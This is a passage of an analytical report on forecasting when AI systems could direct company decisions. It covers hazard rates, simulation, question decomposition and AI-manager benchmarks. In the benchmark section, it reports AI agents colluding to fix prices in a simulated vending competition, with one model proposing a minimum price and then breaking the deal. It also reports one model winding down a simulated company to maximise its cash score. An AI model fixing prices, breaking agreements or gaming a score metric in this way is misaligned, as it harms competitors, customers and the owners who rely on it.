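The simplest way to get from a probability to a date is to repeat the calculation for different years. By the end of 2030, each step might have a 70% chance in the fast world and 15% in the slow one, which gives a total of about 7%. By the end of 2040, the figures might be 99% and 70%, which gives 48%. Together with the 33% for 2035, these totals are three points on a curve showing the chance that the event has happened by a given year. The chance that it first happens between 2031 and 2035 is the 2035 total minus the 2030 total, or about 26%.

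This works, but a calculation based only on whether each step has happened by 2035 can easily leave out the time between steps. For example, a board can't hand over decisions to a competent AI system on the day one appears. The alternative is to treat the date of each step as uncertain and combine the dates.

Some steps can proceed in parallel. Legislators can work on a bill while developers work on dependability, and the company has to wait until both finish. If T1 and T2 are the dates of two independent steps, the chance that both have happened by year t is P(T1 ≤ t) × P(T2 ≤ t). If each step has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032, the chance that both happen by then is 25%. For a 50% chance of both, each step would need a chance of about 71%.

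A milestone that depends on several activities is usually less likely to be on time than any one of them. Project managers call this merge bias. In *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives the example of two tests on a new house that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and a third such test would lower it to 22%. GAO also describes the preliminary delivery of a Coast Guard ship, a milestone that depended on 57 activities. If each activity had had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the rest, the milestone would have had a 56% chance.

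Other steps happen in sequence, so the time each one takes is added. If AI systems are ready in year R and the handover then takes L years, the event happens in year R + L. The median date for the event may not be the median of R plus the median of L. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems become ready at the end of 2028, 40% at the end of 2030 and 20% at the end of 2033, and a 10% chance that they never do. The median is the end of 2030. If the median lag is 4.6 years, adding the two medians gives August 2035.

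The correct method is to calculate the chance that the lag is over by the deadline for each possible start date, weight each chance by the probability of that start date, and add the results. For the kind of lag described in the next few paragraphs, the chance that it is over by the end of 2035 is 65% for a start in 2028, 53% for 2030 and 26% for 2033. The total is 0.3 × 65% + 0.4 × 53% + 0.2 × 26%, or about 46%. The true median is around September 2036, roughly a year later than the sum of the medians, because late starts and long lags delay the date more than early starts and short lags advance it.

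The resolution criteria can add a further lag. If they require AI to have directed a company's decisions for twelve consecutive months, the company has to hand over those decisions by the end of 2034 to count by the end of 2035.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate describes a lag by the chance per unit of time that the wait ends, given that it has not ended yet. If the rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance that the wait is over within *t* years is:

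P(L ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−*h* × *t*)

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. With *h* = 0.15, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%, within five years. The median lag is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *h*, which is 0.693 / 0.15 = 4.6 years. The average lag is 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 years, which is longer than the median because a few waits are very long. (A continuous rate of 0.15 gives 13.9% in the first year. Someone who means exactly 15% a year should calculate 1 − 0.85^5, which gives 56% within five years.)

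Forecasters can estimate a hazard rate from historical delays. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite research that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A median lag of 30 years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.023 per year, or an 11% chance within five years. Sarma and colleagues do not expect AI to repeat that delay, since software spreads much faster than electric motors. The delay is also unsuitable for forecasting the first company to let AI direct its decisions, because a whole sector takes far longer to change than its earliest adopter.

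A constant rate implies that a board that has hesitated for ten years is no more likely to decide in the next year than it was in the first. This seems wrong for handing over a company, at least in the early years, because boards will want a track record, and that record grows with time. The rate could instead be 0.05 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and so on up to 0.25 in the fifth. The yearly rates again add up to 0.75, so the chance within five years is still 53%, but the chance within the first year falls from 14% to 5%. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends on how the rate changes from year to year, as well as on how long the wait is likely to be.

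The rate is also unknown. If it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, the average is still 0.15, but the chance within five years falls to 47%, and the chance of still waiting after ten years rises from 22% to 34%. Using only the average rate therefore understates the chance of a long wait. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) addresses a similar problem in modeling when transformative AI, meaning AI with very large economic effects, will arrive. In its model, transformative AI arrives after a number of breakthroughs. Each month is a trial that may produce one, and the monthly chance of success is itself uncertain.

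Another common choice for a lag is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. It rules out negative lags and allows a few very long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used it to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. They started from the date AI would reach a ceiling on a set of research tasks, then added the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as working without ready-made tests. They put the gaps in sequence by defining each milestone to be strictly harder than the one before.

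For the gap in handling complex codebases, Lifland gave a median of three months and an 80% range of half a month to 18 months. The mean of that distribution is about eight months, nearly three times the median. Adding the medians of seven such gaps would therefore give a total that is much too short.

### Simulating the whole forecast

With several worlds, parallel steps, lags and routes, the formulas become unwieldy. A Monte Carlo simulation replaces them with repeated random draws. For AI direction, it could work like this:

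1. Draw a world, for example fast with probability 0.4 and slow with probability 0.6.
2. Using that world's estimates, draw a date for each step that can proceed by itself, and allow "never" as a result.
3. Draw the lags from the same world's estimates.
4. Work out the date on each route, by taking the latest of any parallel steps and adding the lags that follow.
5. Record the date of the earliest route.
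6. Repeat this thousands of times, sort the dates and read off the percentiles.

Five invented runs show how the estimates combine into a date. In these runs, AI systems are "ready" once they are both competent and dependable. On the open route, the board then takes some years to see a payoff and decide, and the company also has to wait for the law to allow AI systems to direct its decisions. On the approval route, officers come to sign whatever the AI system proposes.

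| Run | World | AI ready | Board willing | Law allows it | Open route | Approval route | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 2029 | 2033 | 2031 | 2033 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2 | Slow | 2036 | 2045 | 2040 | 2045 | 2041 | 2041 |
| 3 | Slow | Never | Never | 2038 | Never | Never | Never |
| 4 | Fast | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2034 | 2036 | 2034 |
| 5 | Slow | 2033 | 2047 | Never | Never | 2037 | 2037 |

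In order, the dates are 2032, 2034, 2037, 2041 and never. The median is 2037. Two of the five dates fall by the end of 2035, so the chance by then is 40%.

Drawing the background conditions first keeps each run consistent. Otherwise, a run could combine the rapid technical progress of a boom with company boards frightened by a slump. GAO recommends nearly the same method for construction projects, using what it calls a risk driver, which is one uncertain cause, such as an immature technology, that lengthens every activity that depends on it. With this method, the analyst also doesn't have to guess a correlation for every pair of steps.

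When steps happen in sequence, shared causes mostly affect the early and late ends of the range of possible dates. When GAO added a 90% correlation between related trades in its model of building a house, the median completion date moved by only one day, from February 25 to February 24, while the date with an 80% chance of completion moved from March 4 to March 9. When steps happen in parallel, shared causes can also move the median. In the earlier example with two steps, the chance that both are complete by 2032 is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always arrive together.

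A real simulation needs many more than five runs. With 5,000, a probability of about one third has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a second set of 5,000 would probably give nearly the same answer. Adding runs reduces this random error, but it doesn't correct for wrong weights on the two worlds.

GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* includes such a simulation that can be checked against what happened, for a medical centre that the Department of Veterans Affairs was building in Las Vegas. The official deadline was August 29, 2011. GAO interviewed 14 experts, put 20 risks into a schedule of 6,098 activities, and got a median completion date of March 1, 2012, with less than a 1% chance of completion by October 20, 2011. The department accepted the building on December 14, 2011, which was 107 days after the deadline and 78 days before the simulated median.

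The actual date fell between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated dates. One result that far from the median doesn't prove the method is bad, because a good method sometimes produces them too. The simulation also assumed that managers would take no further steps to reduce the risks, and they may have taken some. But a simulation of when AI systems could direct companies' decisions has far less information to draw on than this one, which was for a building with thousands of scheduled tasks and many earlier buildings to learn from.

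### Leaving room for never, and for mistakes

A constant hazard rate has an odd consequence. However low it is, the event eventually becomes almost certain. If a forecaster thinks that AI direction may never happen, the simplest correction is to set aside a probability *n* for "never" and multiply everything else by 1 − *n*:

P(event by year t) = (1 − *n*) × F(t)

F(t) is the chance that the event happens by year t, given that it happens at all. With a hazard rate of 0.15 per year, raising *n*, the chance that the event never happens, from 0 to 15% raises the median wait from 4.6 to 5.9 years.

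A forecaster can also let the hazard rate fall over time, if boards that have refused for a decade are becoming set in their views. A rate that starts at 0.15 and declines continuously by 10% a year adds up to 1.5 over all future time, so the chance that the wait never ends is e^(−1.5), or 22%.

In a simulation, runs that end in "never" must stay in the sorted list. Deleting run 3 from the five above would move the median from 2037 to somewhere between 2034 and 2037, and the forecast would then apply only if the event happens. A program that stops at a fixed horizon can cause the same error by accident. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* cuts off its distribution at 60 years to keep the computation manageable. That is reasonable for studying how people save, but rescaling the remaining probabilities to 100% would mean assuming that the event happens within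 60 years. Lifland and Jurkovic reported the upper end of some of their ranges as ">2050", which avoids false precision but doesn't distinguish a late date from no date.

A model can also be wrong in ways that its own percentiles do not reflect, so some forecasters adjust its results using their own judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version of the same kind of forecast, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding at an AI company. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the same project, Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%.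 Nobody can derive these adjustments, but they are published alongside the model's results, so a reader who disagrees can undo them.

Anyone who uses such a forecast as an input should check its assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A forecast of when AI could direct companies' decisions also needs to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose that chance is 25%, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from Halstead's 60% to 20%. The two-world calculation, with the slowdown as the second world, then gives an overall chance of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

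### Which input moves the answer most?

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. In the two-world example, it might look like this:

| Input | Range tried | Chance by the end of 2035 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission step | From hostile law to no legal obstacle | 16.7% to 36.3% | 19.7 points |
| Weight on the fast world | 0.3 to 0.5 | 25.4% to 40.3% | 14.9 points |
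| Chance of each step in the fast world | 90% to 99% | 25.5% to 39.9% | 14.4 points |
| Chance of each step in the slow world | 40% to 60% | 31.6% to 35.6% | 4.1 points |

Under a "hostile law", permission has a 50% chance in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. This lowers the original 32.8% forecast by 16 points, or about half, while removing the legal step raises it by only 3.5 points. An analyst who tested only the removal would wrongly conclude that the law hardly matters. The chance of each step in the slow world matters much less, because five steps at about 50% rarely all succeed, so refining those estimates would change the forecast little.

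The ranking of inputs by importance depends on the range given to each, so the ranges should be about equally plausible. An absurdly wide range can make any input look important.

With a simulation, forecasters can also count how often each step finishes last and so sets the date. In the five runs, the law sets the date only once, in run 4. Forecasters can also remove an obstacle or a route and run everything again. Without the legal wait, run 4 moves from 2034 to 2030, but the median stays at 2037 and the chance by the end of 2035 stays at two in five. If courts or lenders refused to accept officers who approve everything, the approval route would disappear and the median would move to 2045, but the chance by the end of 2035 would again stay the same. Which input matters most therefore depends on whether the reader wants the median, an early warning or the chance by a particular deadline.

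GAO's *Prioritizing Risks* applies the second test to the house. Removing the risk that the design is incomplete moves the 80th percentile 22 days earlier, from April 23 to April 1. GAO keeps that risk out and looks for the next most important one, whose removal saves another nine days. It removes the risks cumulatively because removing one changes which activities delay the rest. For the same reason, the combined effect of several changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

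None of these tests covers the model's structure, which can matter more than any number in it. Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to one uncertain estimate can move some compute-based AI forecasts by decades, and the link from computing power to intelligence in those models is an assumption. When Lifland revised the *Timelines Forecast* models in May 2025, he reran them 5,000 times for each change. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research made one model's median 13 months later and the other's eight months later. Raising software's starting share of AI progress from 50% to 55% made the medians only one and three months earlier, respectively.

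Programming errors can be just as large. In the *Timelines Forecast* model, AI was supposed to speed up research gradually as it improved, but the code was missing a subtraction. In an example halfway through the process, it gave a research speed of 3.06 times normal instead of 1.87. That mistake alone shifted the model's median by about nine months, and the published text was not corrected until December 2025.

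A wide range of simulated dates can still mislead if the model leaves something out. In November 2026, a new estimate by the evaluation group METR implied that AI was speeding up AI progress at one leading company by a factor of 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, but they also started looking for what was wrong with the model.

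## Does splitting the question into steps make the forecast better?

The chain rule always holds, but a forecast made with it is only as good as the estimates people put into it. A forecaster could skip the prerequisites and directly estimate the probability that AI will be directing a large company by 2035. Splitting the question takes much more work, so it needs to bring some benefit.

Splitting the question into steps helps by showing where forecasters disagree. If one says 2032 and another says 2050, the dates alone give them little to argue about. If both have estimated the steps, they may find they agree on how good AI will be and differ only on how long boards would hesitate. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that a forecaster can take someone else's structure and fill in their own probabilities, since it is easier to correct a flawed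 model than to build one.

Splitting the question also lets specialists each judge the part they know. A company lawyer can estimate whether courts would accept a director who signs whatever an AI system proposes. An underwriter can estimate what it would cost to insure the company, even though neither specialist is likely to know much about the next generation of models.

Some steps also resolve early. Forecasters will probably learn whether Delaware has passed its AIC bill years before AI directs any large company. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends clusters of questions that resolve early, like this one, because forecasts are less accurate for more distant events.

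These benefits make a forecast easier to discuss and check, but they don't make it more accurate.

### Experiments on estimating quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other group estimated parts of the answer, such as the share of people who smoked, the number of cigarettes they smoked a day and the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco. The researchers measured each error as a ratio, so an error of 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low.

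For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates made in steps. Splitting did worse in only one of 13 comparisons. It helped most on questions people knew little about. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families. But for the number of postcards that pupils sent to a radio contest, it cut the median error from 831 to 148 in one set of classes and from 351 to 185 in another.

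MacGregor and Armstrong got more mixed results in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), a study with 280 people and ten quantities. The table shows the average error ratios (geometric means) for seven of the quantities.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error when estimated directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
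| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question into steps improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four small ones. Splitting can fail when people disagree about each part as widely as they do about the whole, as they did on the immigration question, because it then replaces one hard question with several. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied together. For example, two parts that are each 20% too high give an answer that is 44% too high.

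In both experiments the researchers chose the steps. Armstrong and his colleagues also ran a small test in which 11 students devised their own steps for two problems and 11 others received ready-made ones. The students who devised their own did worse on both problems, though the differences could be due to chance. People who forecast when AI systems could direct companies' decisions usually have to devise their own steps.

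A more serious limitation is that neither experiment asked for the probability of an event. Splitting helped most when people had no idea how large the answer was and could be wrong by a factor of 90. Someone who thinks an event has roughly a 30% chance is not in that position. MacGregor and Armstrong say that tiny probabilities, such as the chance of dying of botulism (about one in 100 million), might also count as extreme, but they did not test any.

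niplav (2024), a blogger who looked for better evidence, found little. One review that niplav quotes, from 2006, observes that many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith", or on the fact that it leaves a record with which people can defend their forecast. niplav then had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, forecast 100 questions from Metaculus both ways. The split forecasts scored −0.206 and the direct ones −0.439, on a scale where 0 is perfect. niplav had expected the opposite. But if most of the questions resolved as no, any method that lowers probabilities would have scored well, whether or not it improved the model's reasoning.

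### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known objection to splitting the question. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, multiplies their probabilities and gets a tiny number, even for events that are quite likely.

His main example is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put that chance at about 74%. A candidate who has passed four such stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so the later probabilities should have been higher, as they are in the two-world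 calculation.

Yudkowsky doubts that knowing the rule is enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. Avoiding high probabilities can make the final estimate much too low when there are many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 60%. A forecaster who writes 85% for each step, to avoid sounding overconfident, gets about 20%.

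Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method at all, which goes further than his evidence. Silver's forecast is a single case, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The market odds after four stages are better evidence of a mistake than the nomination itself. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics would work was another of Yudkowsky's examples, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method had performed before people called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

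### A disputed case: ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered AI that could do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They estimated ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

- 60% that developers invent the necessary algorithms
- 40% that AI systems can learn faster than humans
- 16% that running them costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work
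- 60% for cheap, good robots
- 46% for enough chips and electricity
- 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation, 90% by delays that AI itself causes, 70% by war, 90% by pandemics and 95% by a severe depression

The product is 0.4%. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and respond to two of the standard objections. They argue that their steps are generic and so cover many technical routes. They also say that they imagined a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded, where companies build chip factories and power stations much faster than today but the risks of war and regulation are higher.

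A commenter on the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called its estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things to go right separately. For example, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, though the commenter conceded that the paper does consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. One author replied that they had not made this mistake, because their probabilities were conditional and the unconditional ones would have been far lower for some steps.

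The critic's point about trade-offs is still a good one. Even with conditional probabilities, if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, neither threshold is a prerequisite. The step for running costs partly allows for this because it combines hardware and software.

Small disagreements about each step also compound. Moving each of the ten figures halfway to 100% would raise the total from 0.4% to 12%. The 60% for algorithms looks low after the progress since 2023, but raising that figure alone to 100% would only raise the total to 0.7%. That progress is weaker evidence about robots, chip factories and war.

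The same trade-off can arise when AI systems direct companies. Boards could accept a system that makes more mistakes than they would like if it earned enough to cover the cost of those mistakes. A forecaster who sets separate fixed standards for dependability and payoff would miss that case.

### Listing routes has the opposite effect

Listing the steps an event requires tends to make it look unlikely, while listing the ways it could happen tends to make it look likely. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can get a higher probability. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" sounds more likely than "death from an accident", although both describe the same event.

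In the theory, people weigh the support for a hypothesis, s(H), against the support for its alternative, s(A):

Judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a forecaster starts with 3 units of support for AI systems directing companies' decisions by 2035 and 7 units against, for a probability of 30%. That probability can change without any new information. Describing three ways it could happen might raise the support for it to 5 units, and the probability to 5/12, or 42%. Describing ways it could fail to happen might instead raise the support against it to 12 units, which lowers the probability to 3/15, or 20%.

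To check that people weren't taking a detailed list as a hint from the researcher, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Karmarkar (2022) cites similar effects on judgments about patients' survival, financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. The theory doesn't fit all the evidence, though. It implies that people's probabilities add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

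Combining small overestimates can add to the effect. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, another EA Forum post, describes this problem, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. If there are ten independent routes to an outcome, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. If a forecaster rounds each chance up to 10%, the total becomes 65%.

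A forecast of AI direction that lists five prerequisites and three routes could have both biases. They might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### Conditional trees

A forecaster can also split a question into a conditional tree, where each event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome but isn't required for it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such trees on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

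The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change their estimate. Question writers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then took about a minute to answer each question. The researchers used these answers, together with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist for longer study.

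Each question's score was the share of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome that they expected the answer to remove. Suppose someone gives the outcome a 10% chance overall, and an earlier event a 20% chance. If they give the outcome a 30% chance when the event happens, they must give it a 5% chance when the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Learning whether the event happened would remove about 14% of their uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

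Most real questions scored far lower. For the superforecasters, the best question averaged 6.3%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The platforms' questions were popular, but nobody had designed them to be informative about extinction. The top question for 2030, about AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of life, averaged 3.55% across eight people, and one person's answer accounted for about 3.1 percentage points of that. The quick first round also did a poor job of picking out the best questions, since one drawn at random from the lower half came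 second among the experts' questions for 2030. Most importantly, the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know before 2030 whether they do or whether they should.

The superforecasters also struggled with the conditional probabilities that any such method needs. Some of their first answers were impossible, such as giving an outcome a 1% chance overall but a 10% chance after an event that is itself 20% likely, which implies at least 2% overall. Later, seven of them worked through sixteen combinations of events. Two raised their overall probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These increases may be due to news in the intervening months or to the effect that Tversky and Koehler described.

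One question close to AI direction was whether, by 2050, either AI systems would perform entire executive roles at top companies or research productivity would be higher than in 1930. The superforecasters gave this a 21% chance on average, and four experts gave it 46%. Because either outcome would be enough, these figures are upper limits on the chances they would have given to AI executives alone.

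### Working rules

No experiment has tested a five-step forecast of a single event decades ahead, so any rules for making one rest on weaker evidence. The simplest rule is to use few steps, each easier to judge than the whole question. If colleagues' answers about the payoff to shareholders vary as widely as their answers about AI direction itself, the shareholder step is probably not helping, and the forecaster could merge it with another.

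Before estimating the probability of each later step, the forecaster should describe a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. It also helps to list the ways the event could fail to happen in about as much detail as the ways it could happen. If there is both an overall and a conditional estimate for the same event, the conditional estimate multiplied by the probability of its condition should never exceed the overall estimate.

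The forecaster should also write down a direct estimate before splitting the question, and then explain any gap between that estimate and the product of the steps. Suppose the direct estimate is 30%, but the forecaster gives the five steps 70%, 60%, 65%, 55% and 60%, which multiply to 9%. The forecaster then decides that the last four were too low for a world in which AI systems are already competent, and raises them to 75%, 75%, 70% and 80%. The product is now 22%. The list also left out the case of the chief executive who signs everything, which adds 5 points from futures where some other step fails. This brings the total to 27% and closes most of the gap.

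The direct estimate could just as easily have been the wrong one. If the 70% for competence still seems right on review and the forecaster finds no route that the steps left out, the 30% may have come from a vivid story about one company. MacGregor and Armstrong cite an earlier experiment in which people with two estimates of the same quantity tended to settle between them. A forecaster who averaged 30% and 9% would get about 20%, but would not have found out that four of the five steps were wrong.

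## What do tests of AI managers measure, and can their trends be extended to a date?

Researchers can measure competence, the first prerequisite, more directly than the others. They build simulated companies and let AI agents run them, which costs little and puts no real money at risk. A forecaster could use these tests to measure how well AI systems manage a company now and, after several generations of models, how fast they are improving.

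### A simulated software company

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had AI agents run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. Each agent starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. Its score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent writes code to use 34 tools and has a database of 19 tables that resembles a real software firm's records. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, add computing capacity, post on simulated social media and negotiate with business customers. At the start of each simulated week, the test clears the agent's working memory, except for its instructions and a file of its own notes.

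The customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality, which rises with the price. Suppose one customer wants a quality of at least 40 for $10 a month and at least 60 for $25. If the product's quality is 50, this customer takes the $10 plan and refuses the $25 one. The agent never sees these limits and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints. The limits also keep changing as tastes shift, rivals improve their products and the economy grows or shrinks.

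Advertising and development cost money immediately but bring in revenue weeks later. In its best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 let the company's cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 before the investment paid off. The older Claude Opus 4.7 mostly reacted to setbacks by cutting spending. It never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only $390,000.

Chen and colleagues revised their results as new models came out. In the latest version, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting balance, and none beat a simple program that follows fixed rules. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, compared with $15.8 million for the program. In an earlier version, the best runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached $27.8 million and $21.3 million, both ahead of the program. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gave an interim figure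 of $47.2 million for Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 had handled some of its requests. Anyone plotting these scores over time has to take them all from the same version.

They are also each model's best result in three attempts. In the earlier version, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in its other two runs. An owner considering handing over a real company would care more about those bankruptcies.

The program had advantages that make the comparison less damning for the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it for the full 500 days, using the same random seed that the models faced, and kept the best. The program also knew which advertising channel worked best for each group, which the models had to discover. A human manager who could repeat the same 500 days 24 times would probably do well too. Still, most models found nothing nearly as good as the program's best plan, which was simply to keep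 prices constant, concentrate on one group of customers and spend heavily on the product.

Cash is a questionable measure of success. In its $27.8 million run, Opus 4.8 chose to cut costs and collect what it could, and it had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. Real owners would usually want the business to still be worth something after the 500 days ended.

The score also depends on the software around the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced their plain set of tools with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, the agents acted less often and did worse. The researchers think this may be because the assistants' instructions were written for software engineering.

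CEO-Bench has no human scores to compare with. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent could earn at most around $2.2 billion. They assume that every customer group signs up and stays, which gives $4.5 billion, and then multiply by 0.49 to allow for friction. The estimate is far above the current scores, but it doesn't show what a competent chief executive would score.

### Vending machines and rival companies

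Vending-Bench, an older test by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending machine business. *Vending-Bench 2*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the second version, which lasts a year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700. Its balance grew fairly steadily once it found suppliers and products that worked, so the test requires less patience than CEO-Bench.

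Chen and colleagues object that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might win a discount by promising to buy a million cans. In CEO-Bench, fixed formulas decide almost every outcome, so empty promises gain nothing, but the formulas also make the customers less like people. A business customer's counter-offers move towards its maximum price by a formula, and the agent can't change that price by charm or bluffing.

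Later results are hard to compare with Fable 5's. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, which is nearly twice Fable 5's, but it was in a different market, where the models had started to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real companies can be prosecuted for fixing prices, so an agent could earn a higher score while becoming less dependable.

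In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied competition more systematically and with newer models. They put eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days, each with $500,000 and a different model in charge. They then replaced one model at a time with a fixed set of rules, keeping the same company, rivals and random seed. The difference between the two runs estimates what the model added.

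OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an average of $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The rules lost $47,000, and the other five models lost more. Yan and colleagues had chosen the rules in separate simulated markets, so this baseline benefited less from hindsight than the one in CEO-Bench. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a few models can now outperform a sensible fixed plan. But 145 of the 216 companies across all the runs ended with a loss.

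Sol earned $132,000 more than the rules did in the same position, while its rivals together earned $221,000 less than they did against the rules. Against Astra, the rivals earned $350,000 more than against the rules, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. So a company's gain from a better AI manager can come partly at its competitors' expense, and such a gain might disappear if all the companies adopted the same model. The first adopters' profits may therefore be a poor guide to what other companies would gain.

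### Predicting which ventures would succeed

In a simulation, the designers decide how the market works. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, instead had language models predict real outcomes that nobody yet knew. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. For every pair of projects, presented in both orders, each model predicted which would raise more. The researchers worked out each model's full ranking from these 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons.

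For comparison, 346 managers recruited online did the same task, and three investors with MBA training ranked the projects under supervision. The human rankings correlated with the actual order at between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human and 50% for a coin toss. Combining forecasts from several models, or from models and people, did not beat the best model alone.

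This is stronger evidence of judgement than a simulation can give, and newer models may do better. However, the sample of 30 projects is small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87, although Csaszar and colleagues found statistically significant gaps between the models and the people.

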